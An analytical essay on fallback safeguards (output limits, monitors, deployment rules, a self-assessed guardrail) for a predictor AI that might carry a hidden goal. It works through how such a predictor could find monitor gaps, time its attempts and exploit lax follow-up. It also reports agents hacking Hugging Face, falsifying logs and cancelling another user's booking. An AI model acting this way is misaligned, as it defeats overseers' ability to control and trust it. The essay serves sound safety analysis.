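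The Scientist AI's designers doubt that such gaps can be closed. In the same research plan, they compare some current safety methods to a cage around a bear cub. Nobody knows whether the cage will hold the adult bear, and people have defeated all the conventional locks tried on AI systems so far. The designers prefer to avoid building an AI that would want to escape. That approach depends on the claim that the predictor has no goals, but the backup safeguards have to work even if the claim is false. If the predictor does have a hidden goal, its output limit and monitor are the kind of safeguards the designers distrust.

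Some evidence suggests that present-day AI systems will get around restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, this incident involved agents, not predictors.

### How much the predictor has to know

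A predictor might have learned that gaps exist and still be poor at recognising them. Suppose it has an internal test that sorts candidate outputs into those it predicts will get through and those it predicts will be blocked. The test recognises 90% of the real gaps, and its false-positive rate is the share of blocked outputs that it wrongly classifies as gaps.

Take 100,000 candidates and a safeguard that misses 1% of them. There are 1,000 gaps, of which the test picks out 900. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also picks out 9,900 of the 99,000 outputs that the safeguard would block. A predictor that chooses at random from everything its test picks out gets through

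900 / (900 + 9,900) ≈ 8%

of the time. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the test picks out only 99 blocked outputs, and the chosen output gets through 900/999 ≈ 90% of the time. Doctors meet the same arithmetic when they screen for a rare disease, since most positive results are false unless the test is very specific.

The table adds a second safeguard that also misses 1% of outputs. If both safeguards miss the same outputs, 1% still get past both. If their misses are independent, only 0.01% do. The internal test now checks whether an output gets past both safeguards, and it still recognises 90% of those that do.

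| False-positive rate of the internal test | Success if 1% of outputs get past both | Success if 0.01% of outputs get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% |

An independent second safeguard can therefore cut a predictor's success from 90% to 8%. To get back to 90%, the predictor needs a test with a hundredth of the false positives. So adding safeguards can help even if the predictor deliberately searches for failures. The size of the benefit depends on how well the predictor models the safeguards, which nobody has measured for a predictor with a hidden goal.

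The most promising reason to expect a poor internal test is that the predictor may be stateless, keeping no memory from one question to the next. A stateless predictor can't learn from repeated attempts which answers get past a safeguard, because it starts each question exactly as training left it. In the Scientist AI, consequence-invariant training also gives the predictor no signal about which answers got past a safeguard, so the two features together rule out learning by trial and error.

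The predictor could still infer how the safeguards work. If it has learned from a large body of text about AI, it will probably know how people build monitors and what mistakes monitors tend to make. Estimating whether a check would flag an answer is also an ordinary prediction problem, the kind its designers want it to be very good at. The developer can make this inference harder by keeping descriptions of her safeguards out of the training data and by changing the safeguards after training. Changes help less if the new safeguard has the usual weaknesses of its type, just as programs from several AI coding tools made the same mistake with circles.

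So statelessness and lack of feedback make the top rows of the table more plausible for a predictor than for an agent that can experiment. They give less reason for confidence in a more capable predictor, because it needs less experience to build an accurate model.

### What happens after a failed attempt

If 1% of outputs pass, even a predictor in the top row gets through 8% of the time, and it may answer thousands of questions. The outcome then depends largely on what the developer does when a safeguard blocks an output.

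Let a be the chance that an attempt gets through, and e the chance that a blocked attempt leads staff to discover the hidden goal and shut the predictor down. If they don't discover it, the predictor makes another attempt at some later question. The chance that it gets through before anyone discovers it is

a / (a + (1 − a) × e).

If a is 8.3% and every blocked attempt leads to discovery (e = 1), the predictor has an 8.3% chance of success. That chance rises to 48% if one blocked attempt in ten leads to discovery, and to 90% if one in a hundred does. Careless follow-up of blocked attempts can therefore help a predictor with a poor internal test as much as a far better test would.

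Statelessness gives little protection here, because a predictor can try again without remembering that it failed. Statelessness does make coordination harder, so a plan that needs a series of linked answers is less likely to work than one that needs a single answer. The formula also treats attempts as independent, which probably overstates the danger. A predictor that is wrong about the monitor will make the same mistake each time, and a deterministic one will give the same answer whenever the same question comes up.

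We can't assume that e would be high, because safeguards also block honest errors, and staff can seldom tell from a single blocked answer whether it was an honest error or a deliberate attempt. Smith and colleagues had the same trouble deciding whether a model's evasive wording was a plan or a habit. If the monitor stops a thousand honest errors for every deliberate attempt, staff will have good reason to treat each new blocked answer as routine.

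But a predictor that expects discovery might not try at all. Suppose a failed attempt is certain to be discovered, and the predictor would then lose nine times what it would gain from success. An attempt is worthwhile only if a × 1 > (1 − a) × 9, that is, if the chance of getting through is above 90%. A predictor with an 8% chance would stay honest for as long as its chance stayed that low, and the safeguards would have worked without blocking anything. This also makes a clean record hard to interpret, because a predictor that waits for a 90% chance will rarely fail.

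### Rejecting the search argument

The search argument depends on all five of its premises, so the developer can resist it by rejecting any one of them. Security engineers reason similarly about locks. Burglars can pick most locks, but locks still work reasonably well because burglars have limited time, don't know every building, and risk arrest.

However, her target is demanding, because she needs all three fallback legs to fail together in no more than one in 2,000 of the cases with a hidden goal. Suppose she grants that the predictor has latitude, that a common gap exists, and that a search succeeds whenever all five premises hold. She can still dispute three premises: that the safeguards obstruct the goal, that the predictor can recognise the gap, and that its failures don't expose it. If these are independent and equally likely, each can have a probability of at most about 8%, since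 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0005.

That multiplication needs to be justified. A more capable predictor is likely to be better both at recognising gaps and at judging which failures staff would notice. It may also be more likely to have the kind of long-term goal that safeguards obstruct. If one factor made all three premises true in the same 8% of cases with a hidden goal, the search would succeed in that 8%, which is 160 times her target.

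## Output limits, monitors and deployment rules when the predictor has a goal

If the predictor has a hidden goal, the developer's safeguards still work, but they are less effective. For example, code can limit each answer to ten bits whatever the predictor's goal is. But the developer usually claims more for a safeguard than the code enforces, and often justifies the rest by assuming, without noticing, that the predictor is honest.

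### How much a number can carry

The Scientist AI's predictor returns a number at a fixed precision of B bits. If B is 10, there are 1,024 possible answers to each question. If users ask N questions in a day, there are 1,024ᴺ possible records of that day's answers, so the answers can convey at most

log₂(1,024ᴺ) = 10 × N bits.

For 1,000 questions this is 10,000 bits a day, or about 1,250 characters of plain text at eight bits each. (An option to abstain adds one more possible output per question, which raises the total by about 1.4 bits.) This capacity bound comes from counting the possible outputs, so it holds for any goal and any level of intelligence.

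Suppose accuracy checks fix eight of the ten bits, because users would notice larger errors. The predictor can then choose only two bits per answer, or 2,000 a day. This count also holds under any goal, but only if the checks are that precise. Two free bits allow four neighbouring values, so the checks would have to catch an answer that is off by four steps of 1/1,024. A single outcome can't reveal an error that small. Over n questions with true probabilities near one half, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Even if every answer is four steps too high, the shift doesn't reach two standard errors until n is about 65,000. At 1,000 questions a day, that takes more than two months, even if every outcome is known immediately.

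The developer can limit the output to 2,000 bits more reliably by having the scaffold round every answer to one of four values. Rounding works even if nobody can spot a dishonest answer, but it makes the answers much less useful, because a 1% chance of harm and a 20% chance could be rounded to the same number.

She also has to count everything else that reaches the users. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scientist AI to return the intermediate statements behind a prediction as an explanation people can inspect. One explanation of 1,000 characters can carry 8,000 bits, four-fifths of the daily limit of 10,000 bits for the numbers. Explanations may well be worth releasing because they help people find honest errors, but she can't release them and still claim that limit. The limit also grows with the number of questions, so a service that answers a million a day passes on up to ten million bits.

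### When a few bits are harmless

A capacity bound limits how much the predictor can communicate, but the developer needs a harm bound, a limit on the damage that any answers within that capacity could lead to. A one-bit answer can determine whether an operator installs a software patch, so the harm bound depends on who reads the answers and what they use them to decide.

The most convincing way to establish a harm bound is to check every possible answer in advance. For a yes-or-no question, the operator can work out what users would do after each answer. If both responses are acceptable, the answer can't cause a catastrophe, even if the predictor chose it for its effects. A ten-bit answer needs 1,024 such checks, although many of them will be nearly identical. Two ten-bit answers that users read together need more than a million. A full day of answers needs 2 to the power of 10,000, so she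 can't use this method for the service she wants to run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) base one design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* on this kind of checking. They define an oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible output would lead to its release, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of permitted answers, none of which leads to its release. To allow more general answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only messages shorter than K. Software can enforce the length limit almost perfectly, but the estimate of K is far less certain because it depends on what a reader might do after reading a short message from a very intelligent system.

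Answers that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But if nobody can verify the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The solution is to verify and reward each answer before asking for the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require an episodic reward, meaning the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer.

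The list of permitted answers still works if the oracle has a hidden goal, and so does verification that people can do without the oracle's help. The episodic reward may not, because it describes the goal the operators meant the oracle to have, and a hidden goal could extend over many answers. The Scientist AI's lack of memory gives some protection because the architecture enforces it. But users can undo part of that protection by including earlier answers with a new question, so the developer would need code that prevents this. The developer would also need a separate argument for running several predictors side by side, since Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single one.

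She could also try to derive a harm bound from accuracy. Suppose users can take an action that is worth b to them but has a probability p of causing harm that costs S. They should act if p × S < b, that is, if p is below the threshold t = b/S. If the reported probability is never more than δ away from the honest estimate, it can change their decision only when p is within δ of t. The expected cost of the wrong decision is then

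|p × S − b| = S × |p − t| ≤ δ × S.

With two free bits, δ is about 0.003, so a dishonest answer can cause a loss of at most 0.3% of the stake. That is small for ordinary decisions but still serious when the stake is a catastrophe. The bound also treats each decision separately, and it requires accuracy on every question, including those whose outcome nobody will learn for years.

### Taking away the motive to manipulate

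Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a counterfactual oracle, which can give long answers but is supposed to have no motive to manipulate the people who read them. Suppose the operators want to predict a quantity F, such as a share price three months from now. The oracle gives an answer o. With some small probability, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it once the true value is known. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and only then read the answer.

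Write U for the event that the answer goes unread. If the score is −(F − o)², the oracle's expected reward is

P(U) × E[−(F − o)² | U] = −P(U) × (Var(F | U) + (E[F | U] − o)²).

The answer can't affect F if nobody reads it, so the variance is the same for every o. The oracle therefore does best by answering E[F | U], its expectation of F if nobody reads the answer. It gets no reward when someone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

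One experiment tested the counterfactual design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. If a company would have made a profit of 6, a published prediction of 6 raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict the profits for unread answers with almost no error, but not the profits that followed a published answer. An oracle that maximised its accuracy on published answers would have predicted 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual design therefore avoids self-fulfilling predictions, but it predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer, and its users may want to know what will happen after they read it.

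The design depends heavily on the oracle's goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities, but they also assume that it maximises the reward they give it. If it has a hidden goal instead, the reward no longer explains its answers. With an erasure rate of 1%, people still read 99% of the answers, and the oracle could choose those for their effects, regardless of its score on the erased 1%. The design guarantees only that the erased answers influence nobody, whatever the oracle's goal.

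*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. This lets users read every real answer, but the safeguard gives no protection if the oracle doesn't plan as its designers intended. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues made a related suggestion for the Scientist AI, which was to ask it for predictions about a hypothetical world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This helps an honest predictor avoid self-fulfilling answers, but a predictor with a hidden goal needn't answer honestly.

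To support the stronger claim, the developer would have to show that training gave the oracle the intended objective. She needs very similar evidence for the goal-free claim, so the counterfactual design is of little use to her as a fallback.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined methods for controlling an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges even in this narrow case. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites it for the conclusion that isolating an oracle gives little assurance of safety if the oracle is misaligned with its users. Bengio and colleagues contrast these attempts at containment with their own aim of training a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

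### What a monitor can see

If the predictor can reach users only through a monitor, users see only answers that the monitor has checked and allowed. The developer can guarantee this whatever goal the predictor has, but the guarantee does not cover how many dangerous answers the monitor recognises.

A narrow output makes the monitor's record more trustworthy. Lu and Bengio report that some of the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents examined had tested this on a small scale. A predictor that returns only a number has no comparable way to falsify the record, because the monitor receives the same number as the user.

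A monitor can't tell from a number such as 0.37 alone whether the predictor reported it honestly. It can check that the number lies between 0 and 1 and whether the question concerns a dangerous subject, but to tell that 0.37 is wrong, it needs its own estimate of the right answer. The monitor therefore needs much of the predictor's knowledge, which makes it harder for a developer to keep the two different.

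She also has to decide which detection rate to rely on. Suppose her test set contains 1,000 dangerous answers, 50 of each of 20 kinds, and the monitor catches all of them except ten of one kind. It catches 99% on average, but only 80% of its worst kind. If the predictor makes only honest errors, she can use the average, as long as her test set resembles the errors in practice. If the predictor has a hidden goal, she should start from the 80%. Even this may be too optimistic, because there could be a 21st kind that she didn't think to test.

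A red team, a group of people who try to get dangerous answers past the monitor, can help her find such cases. If the team finds a kind of answer that the monitor catches half the time, she knows that the worst-case detection rate is at most 50%. If it finds nothing, she learns that the monitor is hard to get past for people with those skills and that much time. To apply this result to a predictor with a hidden goal, she needs to argue that the red team searches at least as well as the predictor would. This may be plausible for a weak predictor, especially if the team has full access to the monitor and unlimited attempts. It becomes less plausible as the predictor becomes more capable than the people testing it.

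### An unrelated monitor or a sister model

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan addresses the capability problem by requiring a guardrail AI to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which makes the guardrail harder to outwit. But the models most likely to match the predictor's capability are those the developer has trained in the same way and on the same data, and these are also the most likely to share its faults.

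Suppose she can choose between two monitors. One is a sister model of the predictor, which misses 1% of dangerous answers in tests. The other is an unrelated and weaker model, which misses 5%. Let c be the chance that, if the predictor has a hidden goal, the sister model has the same goal and lets through everything that serves it. Given a hidden goal, the sister model's miss rate is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.01,

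which is more than 5% as soon as c is above about 4%. So the sister model looks five times better in tests, but even a small chance of a shared goal makes it the worse backup. A deliberate search could raise both miss rates, and the unrelated model might suffer more from it because it is weaker, so this doesn't prove that unrelated monitors are always better. But the developer can't settle the choice by comparing test scores, since the value of c doesn't show up in them. (The Scientist AI's guardrail goes further than a sister model, because the predictor itself supplies the estimate of harm.)

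She could use both, with the unrelated model as a check on the sister model. To support a claim about their detection rates when the predictor has a hidden goal, she would need to know how the two models' training differed, what a strong red team found, and how both models performed against predictors with planted goals. Results from planted goals are hard to interpret, for the reasons Smith and colleagues describe.

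### Watching without blocking

Lu and Bengio propose a silent one-way monitor that can't query the agent, change its inputs or write to any storage the agent can read. It reports by a separate path to a person or an external control. The agent therefore gets no direct feedback about what the monitor detects, whatever the agent's goal, provided the channel really is one-way and the staff's response doesn't reveal the monitor.

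However, a monitor of this kind doesn't block anything itself, so its report may come too late if a user acts on a dangerous answer straight away. Someone must also understand what it reports. Lu and Bengio write that OpenAI staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation in May 2026 but didn't recognise the wider risk. The evaluations continued until security monitoring set off a broader investigation on 19 July.

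The incident also suggests that secrecy about monitoring can backfire. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers in a cybersecurity test, and they believed an automated grader would inspect their records and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, but it checked only whether the answer was correct. Mistaken beliefs about a monitor can therefore provoke harmful behaviour as well as deter it. A predictor that only returns numbers and has no memory is much less able to investigate its monitor, so I would give the incident little weight in assessing the developer's case.

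Lu and Bengio give no detection rates for any of these controls. The controls are reasonable to build, but the developer would have to supply the evidence for P(M | H, L).

### Rules that depend on foresight

The developer needs deployment rules even if the predictor has no goal, because the formal argument by Bengio and colleagues does not cover misuse or adversarial queries. But rules written against misuse focus on the user and the query, and a predictor with a hidden goal can give a harmful answer even when an honest user asks an innocent question.

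Some rules require someone to foresee the kind of failure, and others don't. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difference between approaches to security. A threat-based approach lists the tactics that attackers use or could plausibly use, and prepares defences against them. A functional approach starts from the activities an organisation needs to carry out to stay secure, and can give some protection against threats that nobody has listed. The distinction concerns human attackers, but a developer who worries about an unknown goal has even fewer known tactics to list.

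Lu and Bengio describe an everyday case that shows the difference. An Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user asked it to undo this immediately, but it couldn't. He could have told the agent not to cancel other people's bookings, but only if he had thought of it. If the booking system had let people cancel only their own reservations, it would have stopped the agent without anyone having to predict what the agent would try.

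The developer's possible rules vary in the same way.

| Rule | What someone must foresee | What is left if the predictor has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban listed dangerous questions | Which questions are dangerous | Protection on the banned subjects only |
| Permit only questions whose answers people can verify before use | Which answers people can verify | False answers fail, as far as the verification works |
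| Abstain when the predictor estimates high risk | Which harms to ask about | Almost nothing, because the predictor supplies the estimate |
| Withhold a random share of answers | Nothing | Plans that need many answers become unlikely to succeed |
| Require human approval before action | What the approver should look for | A person has to agree, whether or not they notice the problem |
| Cap the size of any action based on an answer | How large a loss is tolerable | Each loss stays under the cap, but losses can add up |

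Verification is probably the most useful of these rules if the predictor has a hidden goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose answers people can break into small parts and verify one by one. A formal proof is a good example, because software can check each step without trusting the system that produced it. Many of the questions people most want to ask can't be checked this way. One example is which research project to fund, for which they suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project and comparing the results. Whatever the oracle's goal, this comparison can show whether its choices do better than chance, but not whether it chose those projects for some further effect.

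They also warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, as when a forecast that a share will rise leads investors to buy it. Questions are safer when the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The developer can restrict users to such questions, but to identify them she has to predict how readers will react.

If the predictor's own estimates decide when the system abstains, a predictor with a hidden goal has some control over when people go without an answer. The fallback procedure therefore has to be safe every time, including when a confident and correct answer would have prevented harm. Withholding answers at random avoids this problem because the predictor can't control which ones are withheld. If code withholds 10% of answers at random, a plan that needs 20 particular answers has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting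 them all. A plan that needs only one answer still has a 90% chance, and honest users lose a tenth of their answers.

The developer can enforce human approval by having the software refuse to act without a signature. To claim that the approver would stop a harmful act, the developer also needs evidence about what the approver knows apart from the predictor's answer. An approver who sees only the predictor's answer of 0.02 will approve the action even if that answer is dishonest. If the approver is an engineer who has tested the patch on a spare machine, she has a reason to refuse that doesn't come from the predictor. How well approvers do with better information is a separate empirical question.

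### The negation test

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Ee and colleagues recount that one of them began its detonation process. Of its four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. Someone who had asked in advance which mechanisms would still work if the aircraft broke up might have counted far fewer than four.

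The developer can test each backup safeguard in a similar way. She writes out the argument for the safeguard, finds every point that relies on the premise that the predictor has no goal, and replaces that premise with its negation, that the predictor chooses its outputs for their effects. Then she checks whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, she has to find other support for it or accept a weaker conclusion.

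The assumption that the predictor has no goal is easy to miss because a single word can introduce it. One example is "errors" in the claim that the monitor catches 99% of the predictor's errors. If the predictor has a goal, its dangerous outputs are deliberate, so a rate measured on errors doesn't apply to them. Similarly, the claim that the predictor abstains when it is uncertain becomes the claim that it abstains when doing so serves its goal. The claim that the scaffold releases one of 1,024 values per question doesn't change.

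The test applies to each argument that a device is safe, and one device may have several. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, the argument based on its list of permitted answers passes, but the one based on its episodic reward fails. The developer could therefore keep the list and drop the claim that the oracle won't plan across questions.

The negation is arguably too broad, because it includes a predictor that nudges its weather forecasts to please people, which no safeguard needs to stop, as well as one that works towards a catastrophe. She should therefore state which goals and abilities a leg is meant to cover. The accuracy argument, for example, limits the damage from a single decision to δ × S under any goal, but it doesn't cover a goal pursued through many decisions together. If she restricts a leg to goals that concern only the current answer, she needs a reason to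 think a hidden goal would be of that kind.

A safeguard can pass the test and still be weak. "A person signs every order" remains true if the predictor has a goal, but it may provide very little protection. To reach her target of one in 2,000, she still needs estimates of how often the arguments that pass would fail together if the predictor had a hidden goal.

An argument that fails the test can still be useful elsewhere in her safety case. The counterfactual oracle's scoring rule, for example, gives some reason to expect honest answers, so it can support the claim that the predictor has no hidden goal. If she also lists it as a fallback, she counts the same reason twice.

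## A guardrail that relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm

On its own, the Scientist AI's guardrail fails the negation test, because a predictor with a hidden goal could report whatever estimate of harm suited that goal. In a formal argument published in 2026, Bengio and colleagues claim that training will almost never produce a predictor that could raise the risk much despite its own guardrail. Their argument therefore doesn't require the guardrail to work against such a predictor.

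### The withholding rule

Before the scaffold releases an answer q, it asks the predictor how likely harm is if it releases q, and how likely harm is if it releases nothing. Harm here means one event that the designers describe in ordinary language, such as the system escaping human oversight. The rule compares the two estimates in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Write c for the context, which can include a history of earlier queries. Then

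added harm = logit Q(harm | c, release q) − logit Q(harm | c, release nothing),

with negative values counted as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the added harm is at or above a threshold α that the designers chose in advance.

Suppose α is 0.5, and the honest estimates of harm are 1% if the scaffold releases nothing and 2% if it releases the answer. The added harm is 0.70, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If the predictor reports 1.5% instead of 2%, the added harm falls to 0.41 and the scaffold releases the answer. The predictor could also keep the 2% and report 1.5% instead of 1%, which lowers the added harm to 0.29. The same predictor supplies both estimates, and changing either one by half a percentage point is enough to get the answer released.

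### What counts as a dangerous predictor

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which Bengio and colleagues write as P_n and use as their standard of honesty. To judge a predictor Q, they consider its whole deployment, with the guardrail running on Q's own estimates, and ask how much that deployment adds to the risk according to P_n:

a(Q) = logit P_n(harm | deploy Q behind its guardrail) − logit P_n(harm | never release anything),

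again with negative values counted as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers choose for the deployment as a whole.

This definition doesn't mention goals, so a predictor without any goal is dangerous if its errors happen to combine to push the added risk past the limit. A predictor with a harmful goal is not dangerous if its guardrail keeps the added risk within that limit. A dangerous predictor also doesn't have to cause a catastrophe. If A_safe is 1 and the background chance of harm is 1%, a predictor becomes dangerous once it raises that chance above about 2.7%.

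The definition also measures danger against the posterior rather than the world itself. If the training data contain no evidence of some kind of harm, even a correctly computed posterior will underestimate it, and a predictor that underestimates it in the same way won't count as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues focus on harms that require many misjudgements, or very large ones. One of their examples is a system that gradually concentrates economic or political resources in a single actor. In its press release, LawZero says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, rests on assumptions, and gives no absolute guarantee.

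### Training that ignores consequences

The argument relies on consequence-invariant training. Its mathematical definition uses a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A training process that favoured predictors because their answers made heads more likely would break this rule, since it would also have to favour their relabelled counterparts, whose answers make tails more likely.

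Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves up or down a number line, one step at a time. The chance of a step up equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them. But a predictor that respects the mirror symmetry of the line must push up at −3 exactly as hard as it pushes down at 3. It can't steer towards 5, because it would have to push up at both points. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

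Symmetry can make any particular goal unlikely without making goals unlikely in general. If training is equally likely to produce a predictor that aims at any one of 1,000 mutually exclusive outcomes, the chance of each is at most 0.1%, but the chance that the predictor aims at one of them could be anything up to 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many equally likely counterparts a harmful outcome has, but they don't analyse this.

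They require invariance only of the training process, because an imperfect predictor will make lopsided errors during training. They also call it a strong requirement that is hard to certify by watching behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences for future work. Invariance of the training process removes a direct push towards harm, but they need a further argument that training won't reach a dangerous predictor by accident.

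### Loss bands and the bound

The loss J(Q) measures how far a predictor is from the posterior, and only the posterior itself has a loss of zero. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. In each band they consider the share of dangerous predictors among those that random initialisation could produce. R_shell is the largest such share in any band, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share within a band. Their central result is

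P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad times its initial value, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

For example, suppose one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in a high-loss band and one in a billion in a low-loss band. If training multiplies each share by at most 1,000, and 95% of training runs end in the low-loss band, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

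0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.95 × 10⁻⁶,

just under the theorem's bound of one in a million.

The bands matter because a typical random network is a poor comparison for a trained predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper appeared, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. A typical random network can do very little, but the low-loss bands contain only the extremely rare ones that happen to be excellent predictors. The theorem requires dangerous networks to be rare among those too, a stronger requirement that the paper states explicitly.

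Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by algebra once the limit on C_bad is granted, and that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that both are small. For readers who doubt the limit on C_bad, they offer a simpler result that doesn't require it. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so deploying the predictor with the guardrail becomes as safe as deploying the posterior with it. This result holds only as training approaches its ideal end point.

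### Why the guardrail can't count again

Suppose the developer accepts a bound of one in a million. Her tests also suggest that the guardrail misses 1% of harmful answers, so she multiplies the two figures and claims one in a hundred million. Write D for the event that training produces a dangerous predictor and G for the event that the guardrail fails to keep the added risk within the limit. By the chain rule,

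P(D and G) = P(D) × P(G | D) = 10⁻⁶ × 1.

The conditional probability is 1 because a dangerous predictor is by definition one whose guardrail has failed in this way. The bound already includes all the protection the guardrail gives.

Other safeguards can raise the same problem. If the deployment that P_n assesses includes vetted users and human reviewers, the definition of a dangerous predictor also accounts for their protection. The developer may still argue that these safeguards often prevent a catastrophe when the predictor is dangerous, but she needs evidence of how they perform in that case.

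The bound could still be very useful to her. With her 0.1 chance of a hidden goal (H), it would give

P(D | H) ≤ P(D) / P(H) = 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵,

which is fifty times better than her target of one in 2,000, for the harms that the theorem covers. She wouldn't have to assume that any safeguards fail independently. But this would be one leg, and it would depend on dangerous predictors being rare and on training not making them much more common. If either premise is false, the bound fails, and she has no separate argument that the guardrail will hold.

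### Ten thousand errors or one mechanism

Bengio and colleagues give a numerical example of how rare dangerous predictors might be. The predictor acts as guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe psychological damage to many users who were healthy at the start. To let this happen, the predictor would have to misjudge many separate turns of conversation as safe. They take 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors, and suppose that 1% of predictors in a loss band make any given error. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

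0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They present this as a heuristic to give a sense of scale, and the 1% is illustrative. They state that the theorem does not assume independence, because R_shell is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern of errors, however it arises.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. He uses the logarithm of this probability to score how agentic a system is, and infers that highly agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

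But a strong Go program chooses every move with the same search procedure, so the rarity of strong programs depends on how rare such procedures are, not on the odds of getting lucky 100 times. If games lasted twice as long, the calculation would give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, even though the same program would still win.

The errors of a guardrail could have a single source too. Suppose that in some band a share s = 10⁻⁹ of predictors contains a mechanism that produces all 10,000 errors, and that the remaining predictors make errors independently. The dangerous share is then

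s + (1 − s) × 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹,

so R_shell is at least 10⁻⁹. The frequency of each individual error rises from 1% by only about one part in a billion, so measuring errors one at a time would never reveal the mechanism. It could be a hidden goal, but it could also be something as ordinary as a consistent failure to recognise psychological harm that builds up slowly.

The value 10⁻⁹ is invented, and the true share could be far smaller. The size of this share affects how much depends on C_bad. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, training could make dangerous predictors 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more common and the risk would still be negligible. If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and training makes them a million times more common, the risk could reach one in a thousand.

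### The designers' reply

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that one mechanism could produce all the errors. They reply that the harm requires the predictor to keep up a structured pattern of misjudgements, whether the bad outputs come from a hidden search process, an ordinary approximation error or an explanation that involves a hidden strategic actor. A predictor can depart from the posterior in an enormous number of ways at any given level of loss, and they argue that only a tiny fraction of these would sustain a particular harmful plan.

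Training also gives no signal about which predictors are dangerous. It rewards fitting the data and giving coherent answers, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if some feature it responds to, such as gradient size, happened to correlate with danger. Manipulating future data can't improve the predictor's training score, because the dataset is fixed. The predictor is also stateless, so it can't carry a plan in memory from one query to the next.

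They add that people can audit the predictor's explanations. If a plausible-sounding explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its intermediate claims will conflict, and training penalises such conflicts. If the data supported the hypothesis of a malicious agent, a posterior that reflected the data would assign a high probability to harm from that agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

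In an appendix, the paper answers the objection that a competitive AI system has to act, for instance by searching databases or running experiments. It proposes leaving such actions to the scaffold. It acknowledges that if the predictor itself were trained on the results of its own interactions, the theorem would no longer apply and the pressure the design is meant to avoid would return. For errors caused by limited data or computation, it recommends cautious thresholds and abstention when uncertainty is large.

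The lack of a signal towards harm is the strongest part of this reply, since training that never rewards outcomes in the world seems much less likely to create a goal. The claim about sparsity is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues support it with a structural argument but say that they haven't formally established it for specific scenarios.

### How sparsity could fail

A second appendix makes the sparsity claim more precise. Within a loss band, the dangerous share after training is at most

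exp(K_train + K_init + ln N − d × Ψ).

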